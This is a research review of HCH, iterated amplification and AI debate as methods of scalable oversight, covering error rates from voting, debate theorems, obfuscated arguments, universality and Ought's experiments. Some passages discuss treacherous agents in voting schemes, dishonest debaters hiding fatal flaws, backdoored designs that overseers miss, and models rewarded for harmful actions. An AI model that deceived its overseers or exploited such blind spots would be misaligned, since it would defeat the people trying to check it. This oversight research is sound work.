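k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

Half the time, Hugh chooses his random question by thinking of some other question and picking one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. A subquestion that could have come from many different questions is therefore fairly likely, and so counts as simple. If each question has N subquestions, and Q′ is a subquestion of Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

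μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

For example, suppose 1,000 questions about different bridges each have a complexity of 40 bits and 16 subquestions, one of which is always "How does wet gravel behave under load?" The formula gives an upper bound of about 35 bits for the complexity of the gravel question. If a subquestion could have come from only one of the bridge questions, the bound would be 45 bits, so the subquestion might be more complex than the original. To ensure that subquestions are simpler, Hugh has to leave out enough detail that nobody could easily guess the original question from a subquestion.

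If every complicated question breaks down into simpler ones in this way, the copies eventually receive only questions below some level of complexity. The group is then safe from attack if no question that simple is an attack. Christiano suggests testing this directly. A person who produces a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people could produce two million. If they also look for questions that seem likely to cause trouble, he thinks they could match a test of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random questions to contain no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but he does not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

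A test of this size would probably miss the gravel question. A random sample of 100 million questions has a 95% chance of including any particular question with a complexity of 25 bits, but only about a 0.3% chance of including one with a complexity of 35 bits. The copies would have to simplify the gravel question about twice more, at the same rate, before the test was likely to cover it. Christiano says his definition of complexity cannot be the right one. He also added a note to his account of security amplification, saying it had become clear that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

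Breaking questions into smaller pieces gives an attacker less to work with, but it also makes it harder for Hugh to recognise a harmful plan. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates badly, because much of what translators know comes to mind only when they read the sentence. Christiano was prepared to lose some abilities of this kind, but a published reply to his post used translation as an analogy for corrigibility itself. Hugh's sense of what it means to be helpful, and to leave the user in control, may also work only when he can see who is asking and why. In the briefing example, the copies failed to notice the manipulation because each of them saw so little.

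Restricting what each copy sees may do little against bad habits. A commenter on HCH distinguished attacks, which someone has to search for, from attractors, which are patterns of thought that people return to even after a disturbance. A flashing pattern that brainwashes its viewer is a poor attractor, because a small copying error would probably destroy its effect. A familiar bias or a comfortable way of arguing survives such errors and can arise from ordinary human nature, without an attacker.

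### An assumption that researchers could check

"Hugh is well-intentioned" is too vague to test, and nobody needs him to be well-intentioned on every possible input. What the argument needs is a set S of inputs, each consisting of a question and any replies Hugh has received so far, for which the following holds:

- On any input in S, Hugh behaves corrigibly except with a probability of at most ε.
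- When he behaves corrigibly on an input in S, his questions and replies lead only to further inputs in S.

If the original question is in S, no copy receives an input outside S unless some copy has already failed. In a tree of n nodes, where each node handles one input, the chance that any copy fails is at most nε. To keep this chance near 1% in a ten-level tree, ε must be about one in 100 billion. If researchers tried 100 million random inputs from S and saw no failure, they could be 95% confident only that the average failure rate on such inputs was below three in 100 million. At that rate, the ten-level tree could contain about 33 failures. The tree would need enough redundancy to work despite these failures, some of which might have a common cause. S would also have to exclude requests like the one for the most effective briefing, or Hugh would have to know how to refuse them.

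Hugh cannot rely on his own judgment to recognize an input outside S, because he may still feel perfectly sensible after an effective attack. Something has to check the input before he reads it. A simple rule limiting length or vocabulary would do this, but even a 1,000-word vocabulary allows a billion three-word messages, ten times as many as the test covers.

Christiano suggests checking arguments after the fact. Another copy of Hugh reads a summary of the steps that convinced Hugh, without reading the argument itself, and judges whether those steps should have convinced him. If not, Hugh has probably met something he cannot handle. A wrong argument might still pass this check and every further check of the same kind. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and was not sure that such an argument should be called unreasonably convincing.

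Hugh could also refuse any question that makes him suspicious. If he refused one harmless question in 100, about 11 million harmless questions in a ten-level tree would go unanswered. When paulfchristiano introduced HCH, he observed that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

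## Human error, repeated checking and shared blind spots

An honest and careful Hugh still makes mistakes. He misreads a figure or forgets a condition, and in a large tree even very rare slips add up. Suppose he slips once in a billion answers and any single slip spoils the final result. With N = 1,111,111,111 nodes, the chance that nobody slips is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ ≈ 0.33,

so the ten-level tree fails about 67% of the time. A real person is far less reliable. If Hugh slips once in 1,000 answers, the tree will contain about 1.1 million slips.

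A wrong date in one of ten reports may do no harm, but a proof that relies on a false lemma fails, and a bridge that meets nine of its ten safety conditions can still collapse. For questions where a single error can ruin the answer, HCH needs a way to catch errors before they move up the tree.

### Voting on every subquestion

Engineers who build computers from unreliable parts have a standard remedy, which is to do each calculation three times and take the majority result. Hugh can do the same by giving each subquestion to three copies. Let q be the chance that a copy returns a wrong answer. If the copies err independently, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

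3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

Now let e be the chance that Hugh slips in his own part of the work. If he asks ten subquestions, his answer can be wrong only if he slips or at least one of the ten votes goes wrong. The chance of this is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a failure rate that stays the same from level to level satisfies

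q ≤ e + 10(3q² − 2q³).

The copies on the bottom level get no help, so they fail with probability e. If e is 0.001, copies one level up fail with probability at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.000003 = 0.00103. The bound stays near 0.00103 however many levels are added. Without voting, it would grow about tenfold with each level and pass 100% at the fourth.

The remedy works only if Hugh is careful enough to begin with. Treating the bound as an equation and solving for e gives

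e = q − 30q² + 20q³.

As q increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of about 0.0084, at q ≈ 0.017, and then falls. If Hugh's slip rate is higher than 0.0084, or about one slip in 119 answers, no low failure rate solves the equation, and errors grow from level to level. At a slip rate of 1%, the bound is about 3% for a ten-level tree and 26% for a fourteen-level tree, and it passes 100% at the fifteenth level.

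John von Neumann found a similar threshold for computers. Schulman (2003) explains that the part that counts the votes can fail too, and that if it fails at least one time in six, majorities of three cannot make a computation reliable. Hugh's threshold is much lower because each of his answers depends on ten votes, and a wrong result in any one of them is enough to mislead him.

Voting also makes the tree much larger. Each copy of Hugh now asks 30 others instead of ten, so a ten-level tree grows from 1.1 billion nodes to about 20 trillion. Iterated amplification would avoid most of this extra computation, since each round needs only Hugh and 30 calls to the current model, but any mistake the model picks up in training then counts towards e.

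Nobody checks the Hugh at the top, so the tree's failure rate can't be lower than his own error rate. Running the entire tree three times and taking a majority vote would reduce the failure rate from about one in 1,000 to about three in a million, provided the votes are counted reliably.

### Votes without a single right answer

A program can count votes on yes-or-no questions, but if three copies of Hugh each design a bridge, they will produce three different designs. Christiano's 2016 proposal for reliability amplification addresses this by having three agents discuss the question and each propose an answer. Each agent then marks every proposal it approves of, and the group chooses at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

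Suppose each of the three agents has a 1% chance of being treacherous. The chance that two or more are treacherous is about 0.03%, and the chance that exactly one is treacherous is about 3%. If the group chose at random in that second case, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The gain therefore depends on whether two honest agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they let the bad one through one time in ten, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

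Christiano noted that this may be impossible. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each agent picks one of the hundred at random, and agents with different good answers cannot agree that both are good. The bad answer then looks like any other, so voting cannot push the failure rate below 1%. A treacherous agent that is much cleverer than the others could also win approval for subtly harmful proposals. Arguing and voting also leave less time to work on the question.

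In a long project like the bridge, each copy may have its own plan. Choosing one copy's first step then commits the group to a plan that only that copy fully understands, and if that copy fails later, the others cannot carry on. Christiano proposes that the group write down a shared plan that any member could follow.

Christiano hoped to alternate this kind of checking with amplification. If amplification multiplies a small failure rate by a constant and checking roughly squares it, as majority voting does, the two together reduce the failure rate as long as it starts low enough. If checking only divides the failure rate by a constant, amplification has to add more ability than the extra checking takes away. He thought this plausible but far from certain. He expected that if checking did not work well, cascading failures could make it impossible to build a capable system out of weak ones.

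### A million steps without an error

Voting has succeeded on one very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

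Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. They repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they had found that such answers often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

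Their analysis shows why a small lead is enough. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the winner is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. Suppose p is 0.999, which is roughly the accuracy they report for short answers. With a lead of two, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 35%. With a lead of three, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and the chance is 99.9%.

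The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A tree of 1.1 billion nodes would fail 67% of the time with a lead of three, but about 0.1% of the time with a lead of four.

Hugh's work is much less orderly than the task Meyerson and colleagues gave their model. They supplied the strategy in advance, so the model never had to work out how to divide the problem, which is a separate difficulty for HCH. Every move also had one right answer, and a program could count the votes by looking for exact matches.

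Meyerson and colleagues also had some evidence that errors were independent. When they ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. But at one error in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to detect a weak tendency to fail on the same moves. The full run did show such a tendency. Before they filtered out long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. They warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

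### When every copy makes the same mistake

A commenter on Christiano's proposal observed that voting makes errors more likely on questions that an agent usually gets wrong. If each copy of the agent has a 60% chance of answering a question wrong, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Waiting until one answer is three votes ahead raises this to 77%.

HCH is especially vulnerable to this problem because every node is the same person. If Hugh believes that wet gravel is as strong as dry gravel, all three copies will say so, and so would a hundred more. Copies who start in the same state and receive the same words might even think the same thoughts, in which case the extra votes add no information.

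A small change to the earlier calculation shows how much independence is needed. Suppose that with probability c the three copies act as one, so that they are all right or all wrong, and that otherwise they err independently. The bound becomes

q ≤ e + 10[cq + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)].

With e = 0.001, the failure rate settles at about 0.0023 if c is 5%, but it can't settle at a low value if c is above about 7%. Even if Hugh made almost no mistakes, c would have to stay below 10%, since otherwise each level would pass on at least as many errors as it received. If gpt-4.1-mini had c = 10% and made ten errors in 10,000 moves, there would still be about a 35% chance that two runs on the same moves showed no shared error.

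This formula still treats the three copies' errors as independent most of the time, which is too optimistic if the copies also split questions in the same way. They would then ask the same subquestions and get the same wrong answers. In that case the ten-level tree contains only about 1.1 billion different questions, however many copies vote on each. If Hugh has a firm misconception about one question in a billion, the chance that the tree includes at least one such question is again 67%.

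Rewording the questions, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest for language models, may remove errors that depend on the wording, but it won't correct Hugh's misconception about gravel. Consulting copies of other people might correct it, though people with the same education may share the misconception, and the answer would no longer be Hugh's own considered judgment.

AI systems may be worse than people in this respect. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research may produce more correlated outputs than different people would, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. It also warns that training will tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. According to the version posted on a forum, existing methods of supervision have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Hugh would have the same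 difficulty if he treated ten replies from copies of himself as the testimony of ten independent witnesses.

Experiments in which people successfully check AI answers may also make checking look more reliable than it is. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple checking methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the checkers knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and a copy of Hugh has no such advantage when checking another copy.

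### Debates before a judge who is always right

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other chooses one to attack. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle directly. The judge therefore follows a single path through a tree of arguments that may be as large as HCH. Researchers have proved several theorems about when this works, and each depends on a mathematical model of the judge.

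*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as an oracle that anyone can question. In the simplest case, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The task is to carry out a set of instructions that takes T steps and includes questions to the oracle. One debater writes out all the steps, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of questions to the judge does not grow with T.

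In one variant, the debaters find the disputed step by halving the task. One debater states what the situation should be midway through, and the other chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a task of a million steps.

Real people do not always answer the same way, so another theorem covers an oracle whose answers vary randomly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves out a study and claims that three in four people would find a serious flaw in it. If the other debater disputes this figure, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

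This version needs a stability condition, because small differences in judgment can add up over many steps. A task is K-Lipschitz if changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. For a task of T steps, K may be as large as a constant multiple of T. Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure.

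The number of questions to the judge grows with K² but not with T, unless K itself grows with T. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written in the paper samples human judgment about 20 million times on the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

Both theorems still apply when a debater invents its own plan, as long as people could in principle check every step of the plan and the case for it. But they define the right answer as the one the instructions would produce with the judge's answers filled in. They show that a short debate can report what a very long process of human checking would conclude, but not that the conclusion is true. If the judge believes that wet gravel is as strong as dry gravel, an honest debater has to argue from that belief.

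Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that judges who are wrong about some questions remain an open problem. A more recent paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), extends proofs with a single AI prover to tasks that consult an oracle. This approach has no second debater, but it still needs an oracle that gives the right answers.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step of a huge argument may be impractical, so debaters may expand only the part in dispute. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report on tests of such debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They offer no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments", which they warn may limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

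For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. Whichever range it chooses, its opponent divides that range into ten smaller ones. If only one claim in each round is false, an honest debater who guesses has a one in ten billion chance of choosing the false claim in all ten rounds.

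A limited HCH can mislead itself in the same way, even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose ten billion copies of Hugh each spend a day searching one small range for a factor of a number, find nothing and answer "almost certainly no factor here". Nearly all of them are right. But if each node above them shortens this to "no factor", the Hugh at the top concludes that the number is prime. Repeating the search would produce the same reports. The tree would do better if the copies passed up their small doubts, because ten billion tiny probabilities can add up to near certainty that a factor exists.

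*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that uses such doubts. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She scores points if Bob's next estimates, or the judge's verdict in the last round, show an error in that direction.

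Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. If Alice picks one at random, his estimate will usually be off by only 0.1, so she gains little. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a bounded amount.

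However, an honest Alice may lose if Bob places a little doubt on many subclaims. To rule this out, her argument must be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, even if the errors tend to occur together. For example, an argument that most studies of a drug support it has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. The July 2026 version of the paper uses a corrected definition of stability, because the main theorem of an earlier preprint contained an error.

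The table summarises the main results. In the last two rows, d is the depth of the argument, ε and η are small tolerances, and a is the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly.

| Result | Judge | Stability condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023, fixed answers | Always gives the same answer, which counts as right | None | The honest debater always wins |
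| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023, varying answers | Answers at random, with probabilities that count as right | The task is K-Lipschitz | The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025, scores | Always gives the same answer, which counts as right | ρ-stability, but only to protect an honest Alice | An honest Alice expects at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on most questions, and Bob can hold her average to a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η |
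| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025, result of training | Same as above | ρ-stability on nearly all questions | Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions |

The last guarantee applies if training leaves Alice with her best strategy against a Bob who always adapts to what she does. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that can arise. Both this condition and ρ-stability may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 10, that allows only about 2.4 exceptions per billion questions.

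The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, which is about a million in this example and ten billion if ρ is 10. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ. Here q is the number of subclaims in each round, so with ten subclaims this factor alone is about a billion. One researcher admired the proof but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down.

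None of these results meets all three tests for an argument about HCH. They do apply to arguments of finite size, although the 2023 paper states most of its bounds only up to a constant. But they assume that the judge answers small questions correctly, and whether those answers are reliable is part of the dispute about HCH. Researchers also can't find K by studying one person at one node, because K describes the whole task.

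Stability is more promising, since ρ describes how a single conclusion depends on the replies beneath it. Researchers could change a few of the replies that Hugh receives on questions with known answers and record how often his conclusion becomes wrong. Because ρ-stability allows errors to occur together, it would also give a bound for HCH without assuming that the copies are independent:

q_new ≤ e + ρq_old,

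where q_old is the failure rate one level down and q_new is the failure rate of the copies who read those replies. Unfortunately, this bound is weak. With e = 0.001 and ρ = 4, it passes 100% at the sixth level.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests how a debate might tolerate a judge with misconceptions. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions under some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may then change the judge's answers however he likes on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ.

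Suppose Bob can rewrite the judge's answers to any fraction ε of questions. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on the judge being right about any particular set of questions of that size. For example, she may argue that the river bed will carry the pier because wet gravel is strong. Bob can defeat this by rewriting one answer. A case also supported by drilling samples, load tests and the history of nearby bridges is harder to defeat, unless he can rewrite enough of the answers on those subjects too. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that holds even if the judge is wrong about any fraction ε of questions.

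Bob must choose his set before the debate, because otherwise he could reject whichever answers turned out to be inconvenient. A complete list of the questions would be too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and restoring it to the same state each time someone asks whether Bob rejects a particular answer. Sampling questions from μ then shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff has to work out his choices before he knows how the debate will go, which Irving thinks could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but is not sure how to make this work.

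The choice of μ is a more basic difficulty. Suppose Hugh is right about 99.9% of the questions that people normally ask. Questions about river beds may make up less than 0.1% of these, so he could be wrong about all of them. But almost all the questions in a tree for planning a bridge might be about river beds. Skilled debaters could also steer the argument towards strange questions on which the judge is unreliable.

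Developers could instead measure the judge's errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can collect these questions, but they still have to assume that the judge gets only a small fraction of them wrong.

A commenter doubted that many narrow questions have arguments of the kind Irving needs, because the answers relevant to one question may be such a tiny fraction of μ that Bob can rewrite them all. The comment used the example of an oracle that reports whether a computer program will ever stop. If Alice cannot work this out herself, Bob only has to replace the few answers relevant to her program.

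Readers also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply proposed comparing the judge's answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time, which would help if developers also knew μ. Another option was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would find the largest error rate the system can tolerate, but the judge's actual error rate might be higher. The comparison with larger teams is more informative, but a team of Hugh's copies would miss every misconception they share. To find those, researchers would have to compare Hugh's answers with other people's or with the results of physical tests.

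## Whether the human can break hard questions into answerable ones

Voting and debate can catch mistakes in the parts of an argument, but someone has to divide the question into parts first. The researchers worked out the division for the million-step puzzle in advance, whereas Hugh in HCH has to divide questions himself, often ones that nobody has divided before.

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions that people can answer with little context. Ought (2018) set out to test whether this works when those people "don't know the big picture". The weak form of the hypothesis, that many useful tasks can be split this way, is plainly true, since every production line depends on it.

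An argument for HCH needs the much stronger claim that whenever Hugh receives a question he can't answer alone in a day, he can find smaller questions whose answers would let him answer it. The same must hold for each smaller question, until the copies at the bottom of the tree can answer without help.

Splitting every question well is hard because a tree contains so many. Suppose Hugh finds a good split for 99% of the questions he receives, and his failures are independent. If he splits each question into ten, the top three levels contain 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 questions, and the chance that he splits all of them well is 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. One bad split doesn't necessarily ruin the answer. But asking more copies of Hugh the same question may not correct a bad split, because they will probably overlook the same approach.

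How far Hugh has to break a question down depends on how long he has to think. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the thinking time. With forty years per copy, Hugh could train as an engineer and design the bridge alone, but with a minute he could barely read the question. Harth thought it unclear whether any choice of human would make HCH's answers superintelligent with an hour per copy.

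### From no calculus to general relativity

paulfchristiano guessed that a ten-level tree with a day per node might get from no calculus to general relativity, and cousin_it objected that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus. Suppose a beginner needs 200 hours and a copy works for ten. Then no copy gets through more than 5% of the course, however many copies there are.

The tree could still use calculus if no single copy has to know all of it. Suppose a stone has travelled t² metres after t seconds, and a copy needs its speed at t = 3. He can ask another copy how far the stone travels in the next thousandth of a second. That copy needs only arithmetic to find the answer, 0.006001 metres, which gives a speed of about 6.001 metres per second. Other copies could notice that the speed is always close to 2t and send that rule back for others to use.

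The harder step comes earlier, when somebody has to think of measuring speeds over shorter and shorter times. Later, somebody has to suspect that gravity is connected to the shape of space and time. Hugh can ask his copies which new ideas might help, but he has to recognise a good suggestion and has only a day to understand why it is good. cousin_it asked paulfchristiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but the thread ends without a reply, so nobody there explained how these steps would happen.

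### Knowing as much as the systems it judges

A less capable HCH would be dangerous as well as less useful, because people would also rely on it to judge advice from other systems. Christiano gives the example of a computation that proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take control. Even if every copy of Hugh is honest and careful, HCH will approve the design if none of them can discover the backdoor.

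Iterated amplification has the same problem, because Hugh and his assistants judge the behaviour of the model they are training. If the model can predict a consequence that they can't, they may reward it for a harmful action.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defines a property that would address this. Roughly, a question-answering system is ascription universal if it is at least as well informed as any simpler computation.

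To make this precise, Christiano first needs a way to say what A and C each believe. One can ask A, but C may not answer questions, so an outsider has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if a program outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, one can say that the program knows the number is prime. One can also assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to C, and A has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes. Christiano leaves "reasonable" vague, except that the method must not do the hard work itself.

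He then compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third party, here Hugh. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X,

E_Hugh(X | Φ) = E_Hugh(E_A(X) | Φ),

where Φ is any simple, well-behaved statement about what A and C believe. Suppose Hugh learns that HCH gives the bridge a 70% chance of being safe, while the behaviour of a design program implies 90%. If HCH dominates the program, Hugh's own probability should now be 70%. If he would move to 80% instead, he must think that the program has picked up something that HCH missed.

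No fixed system can dominate every computation, since some computations are far larger than it is. Christiano therefore lets the system A grow with the computation C, and hopes that A needs to be only slightly more powerful than C. One of his candidates for A has HCH rate every possible piece of advice up to a certain length, then answer with the help of the piece it rates most informative. Another is max-HCH, which gives whichever answer Hugh would rate highest if he could consult max-HCH. Christiano wants max-HCH with a budget of kn to dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.

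Some computations look easy for HCH to match. Suppose a program searches for rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", that fit past cases, and draws conclusions from those rules. HCH can examine the same cases. If the odds against a rule start at 1,000 to 1, and each of 20 cases is twice as likely if the rule is true, the odds end at about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. HCH can then follow the program's deductions and reach the same conclusions. If one program designs another, HCH can first learn what information the first program used and why that information suggested the new program would work.

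Christiano worries more about programs that "just work". He describes one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers that must satisfy certain constraints, then reading off one entry. HCH can check the program's record and learn to trust that entry. The rest of the table may also contain accurate information, but to use it, HCH has to work out what each row stands for. Christiano thinks a sophisticated enough reasoner could probably find an interpretation that explains both the constraints and the program's success, though he calls this discussion "pretty speculative".

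Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. If it is, then whenever a model favors an action because of information it has, the team judging the model can take that information into account. Universality would also help with ideas that spread inside the tree because they are persuasive. Christiano expects such ideas to spread in any large enough group of people, and wants a universal system to be better informed than whatever it produces.

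However, universality can't serve as a premise in an argument for trusting HCH, because its equation already requires Hugh to trust HCH, which is what the argument would have to prove. Universality is also stricter than Total Trust. If Hugh learns only that HCH gives a probability very close to 90% that the bridge is safe, his own probability must move to about 90%, as under Reflection. The modest engineer fails this condition because her 90% lets Hugh infer that the bridge is certainly safe, yet she is still worth consulting.

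Dominance concerns only what Hugh expects, as with the woman's trust in her almanac. Christiano accepts this. He argues that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, and that a technique that removes the reason for that expectation has succeeded, even though bad things may still happen.

HCH also has to know every particular fact Hugh knows. A commenter gave the example of a random number Hugh has just thought of. This requirement conflicts with the plan to protect copies from misleading messages, because copies who read only fragments can't use everything Hugh knows.

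Christiano suggested judging such a system from the viewpoint of someone with the same limits. The commenter replied that people have no obvious reason to trust a viewpoint more limited than their own. Christiano answered that he would be reassured to learn that an AI looks safe to anyone who knows little chemistry, but he agreed that a good definition would not lead to such statements.

### Experiments with people

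Ought tested how well people can divide intellectual work. In one experiment, participants took turns working on programming problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles. Each person had about ten minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next.

*Solving math problems by relay* reports on an experiment in which people took turns working on a problem and left notes for one another. A participant told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that the notes were mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. But someone in the discussion of the report remembered one part that could be solved separately. A puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a person could write that program in ten minutes without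 understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted much of this. For one problem, he expected a relay to need over 50 times as much work as one person, or more than 250 hours (1,500 ten-minute turns). He thought a problem that takes one person 45 minutes would be more feasible, possibly because a later participant would find the solution and ignore the earlier notes.

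Ought (2018) built its Relay app to see what strategies people would find without having to ask and answer questions recursively. A relay participant inherits unfinished work and has to make sense of it, whereas a copy in HCH receives a question written for him and gets finished answers to his own questions. The relay is good evidence that handing over half-finished work can use up most of ten minutes, but weaker evidence about a person with a day and a well-written question.

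By late 2019, Ought had switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

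The judges estimated how likely each claim or subclaim was to be true, given the evidence in front of them. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
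| The claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The figures in the table are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the data. Under another rule, the accuracy for arguments with subclaims was 59%, and 40% of the claims that passed were false. Ought could not establish that these longer arguments worked better than quotes alone.

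Some of the mistakes show why a question may be hard to split. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as criticism of immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one activist had graduated from college, but no short quote did. A judge who saw only a few hundred characters therefore could not tell that the claim was false, though any reader of the full review could.

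Judges also overlooked missing evidence. Ought looked closely at nine false claims that had passed under one of its rules, and thought this oversight had contributed to eight of the mistakes. The second expert could reply only with quotes from the review, so they couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

In this experiment, experts who had read the whole review chose the subclaims, so the participants did not have to split any claims themselves. Ought had also told the experts to write claims that suited arguments of this size. A copy of Hugh, however, has to choose his subquestions before he knows which evidence will matter.

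### The comparison with organisations

In 2022 Wentworth argued that the failure of the relay was predictable, because companies and government departments already show how badly people divide up intellectual problems. He thought most of their employees were honestly trying to help. In his example, a business owner knows what the business needs from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert on contracts would usually write a better one than the two produce together. For centuries, people have had good reasons to get better at dividing up this kind of work.

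Wentworth granted that some problems, such as manufacturing, split well. But an alignment plan that relies on splitting problems has to split every subproblem that comes up, and a single one that people can't split may be enough to make the plan fail.

An engineer who agreed with him said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to one another. The best remedy for a fault in the device's laser may be a change to the software, and nobody will see this unless one person understands both. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. In HCH, the copy working on the laser might never learn that anyone could change the software.

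Wentworth doubted that HCH would escape these problems just because its copies share interests. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another participant gave an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The members of his household trusted one another to be honest, but often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do. They solved the problem by charging each person a fixed price per unit of infection risk. The hard part had been finding out how much one person's choice mattered to the others, and their honesty did not make that easier.

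Shah pointed out that a human organisation has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas AI developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy of the model can follow it. Wentworth accepted this but thought that if the case for HCH depends on such procedures, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people now.

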